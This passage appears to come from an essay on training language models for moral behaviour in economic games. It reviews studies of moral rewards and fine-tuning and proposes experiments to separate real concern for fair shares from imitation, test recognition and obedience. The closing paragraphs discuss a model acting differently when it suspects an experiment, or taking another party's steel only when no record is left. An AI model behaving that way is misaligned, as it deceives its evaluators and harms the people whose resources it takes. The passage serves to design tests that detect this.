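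All four rewards also included a penalty of 6 for any answer that wasn't one of the two permitted actions. The selfish copy learned to defect, the utilitarian copy learned to cooperate, and the deontological copy almost never defected against a cooperator. Models that first learned to be selfish largely unlearned that behavior when Tennant and colleagues switched to a moral reward halfway through training.

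The prompts labeled the actions "action1" and "action2" and never named the game. They also included a request for the action that would earn the highest possible score, even when the model's reward was moral. In later tests the opponent moved at random, so cooperating earned 1.5 points on average and defecting earned 2.5. The utilitarian copy cooperated anyway, so it wasn't following the request for the highest score. But further tests gave reason to doubt that it had learned to maximize total welfare.

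| Change in the test | What the models did |
|---|---|
| New names for the actions, in the same order | mostly kept their trained strategies |
| Four other games with different payoffs | the deontological copy still rarely defected against cooperators, and the utilitarian copy almost always cooperated |
| Old names with their meanings swapped | selfish copies looked moral, and moral copies looked selfish |
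| Rows and columns of the payoff table both reversed | selfish copies looked more cooperative than moral ones |
| Familiar situation described without payoffs | chose closer to random, but still leaned towards their trained strategies |

In one of the new games, each player gets 4 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. A utilitarian should defect, but the utilitarian copy kept cooperating. It had learned to choose an option that used to produce a high total. When the meanings of the names were reversed, it chose the harmful option.

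The deontological copy did better because its rule fits every game in which one action counts as cooperating. It also responded to its opponent, mostly defecting after the opponent defected. But *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model had learned anything general. Tennant et al., in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, acknowledge that fixed moral rewards are simple and inflexible, and suggest combining them with rewards learned from people's preferences.

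Another method is to show a model the choices that a moral agent would make. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes GPT-4o on choices calculated from economic formulas. One set comes from a selfish agent, and the other from an agent that gives some weight to what it would get if its partner acted as it does. In the prisoner's dilemma used above to illustrate contracts, an agent of the second kind cooperates once that weight reaches one half. A model trained this way might learn the reasoning behind the choices or only the choices themselves.

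*Pedagogical Games* (ICML 2026) offers better evidence that moral training can carry over. It reports that a model fine-tuned only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. Only training on repeated public goods games had this effect; pairwise games about returning favours did not. The games' complexity also had to suit the model's abilities. The improvement can't be a habit of choosing particular action names, but a general tendency to avoid harm does not amount to a concern for fair shares.

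### Telling the explanations apart

To test the three rival explanations, researchers need to change one thing at the store and keep everything else the same.

| Explanation | Change to make | What A does if the explanation is right | What A does if it values fair shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | let A find out, at no cost, how its choice affects B | declines about as often as people do | finds out |
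| Recognition of a test | hide the same choice inside an ordinary job | acts differently than in the laboratory version | acts about the same |
| Obedience to the prompt | tell A to maximize output, and that it may take B's units | takes 8 | leaves B's share, unless the gain is large enough |

The first test works because people often avoid learning whom they are hurting, so a model that imitates them will choose differently from one that cares about B. But a model that imitates people's ideals rather than their behaviour would still check whom it was hurting, so detecting it requires another change. Suppose B already has 6 units from elsewhere and A has none. If A takes 8 from the store and leaves 2, both end up with 8. An A that repeats the usual answer will take 5, while an A that cares about equal totals will take 8, even though taking 8 counted as exploiting before.

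For the second test, A could be ordering steel for a factory and come across B's delivery among hundreds of routine records. The third test gives A permission to take B's units because a model might otherwise understand "maximize output" as a human employee would, and assume it excludes theft. Once A has permission, obedience gives it no reason to hold back. Researchers could then raise the gain from taking the units to measure how strong A's concern is, as in the desert experiment.

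A separate comparison should test whether secrecy changes A's behavior. If A takes B's steel only when doing so leaves no record, its fairness was probably instrumental. Telling A that nobody will ever know is a poor way to test this, because experimenters say it far more often than employers do, so A may suspect an experiment. It would be better to let A discover from the company's software that some transfers leave no record, and then compare how it handles those transfers with how it handles the rest.
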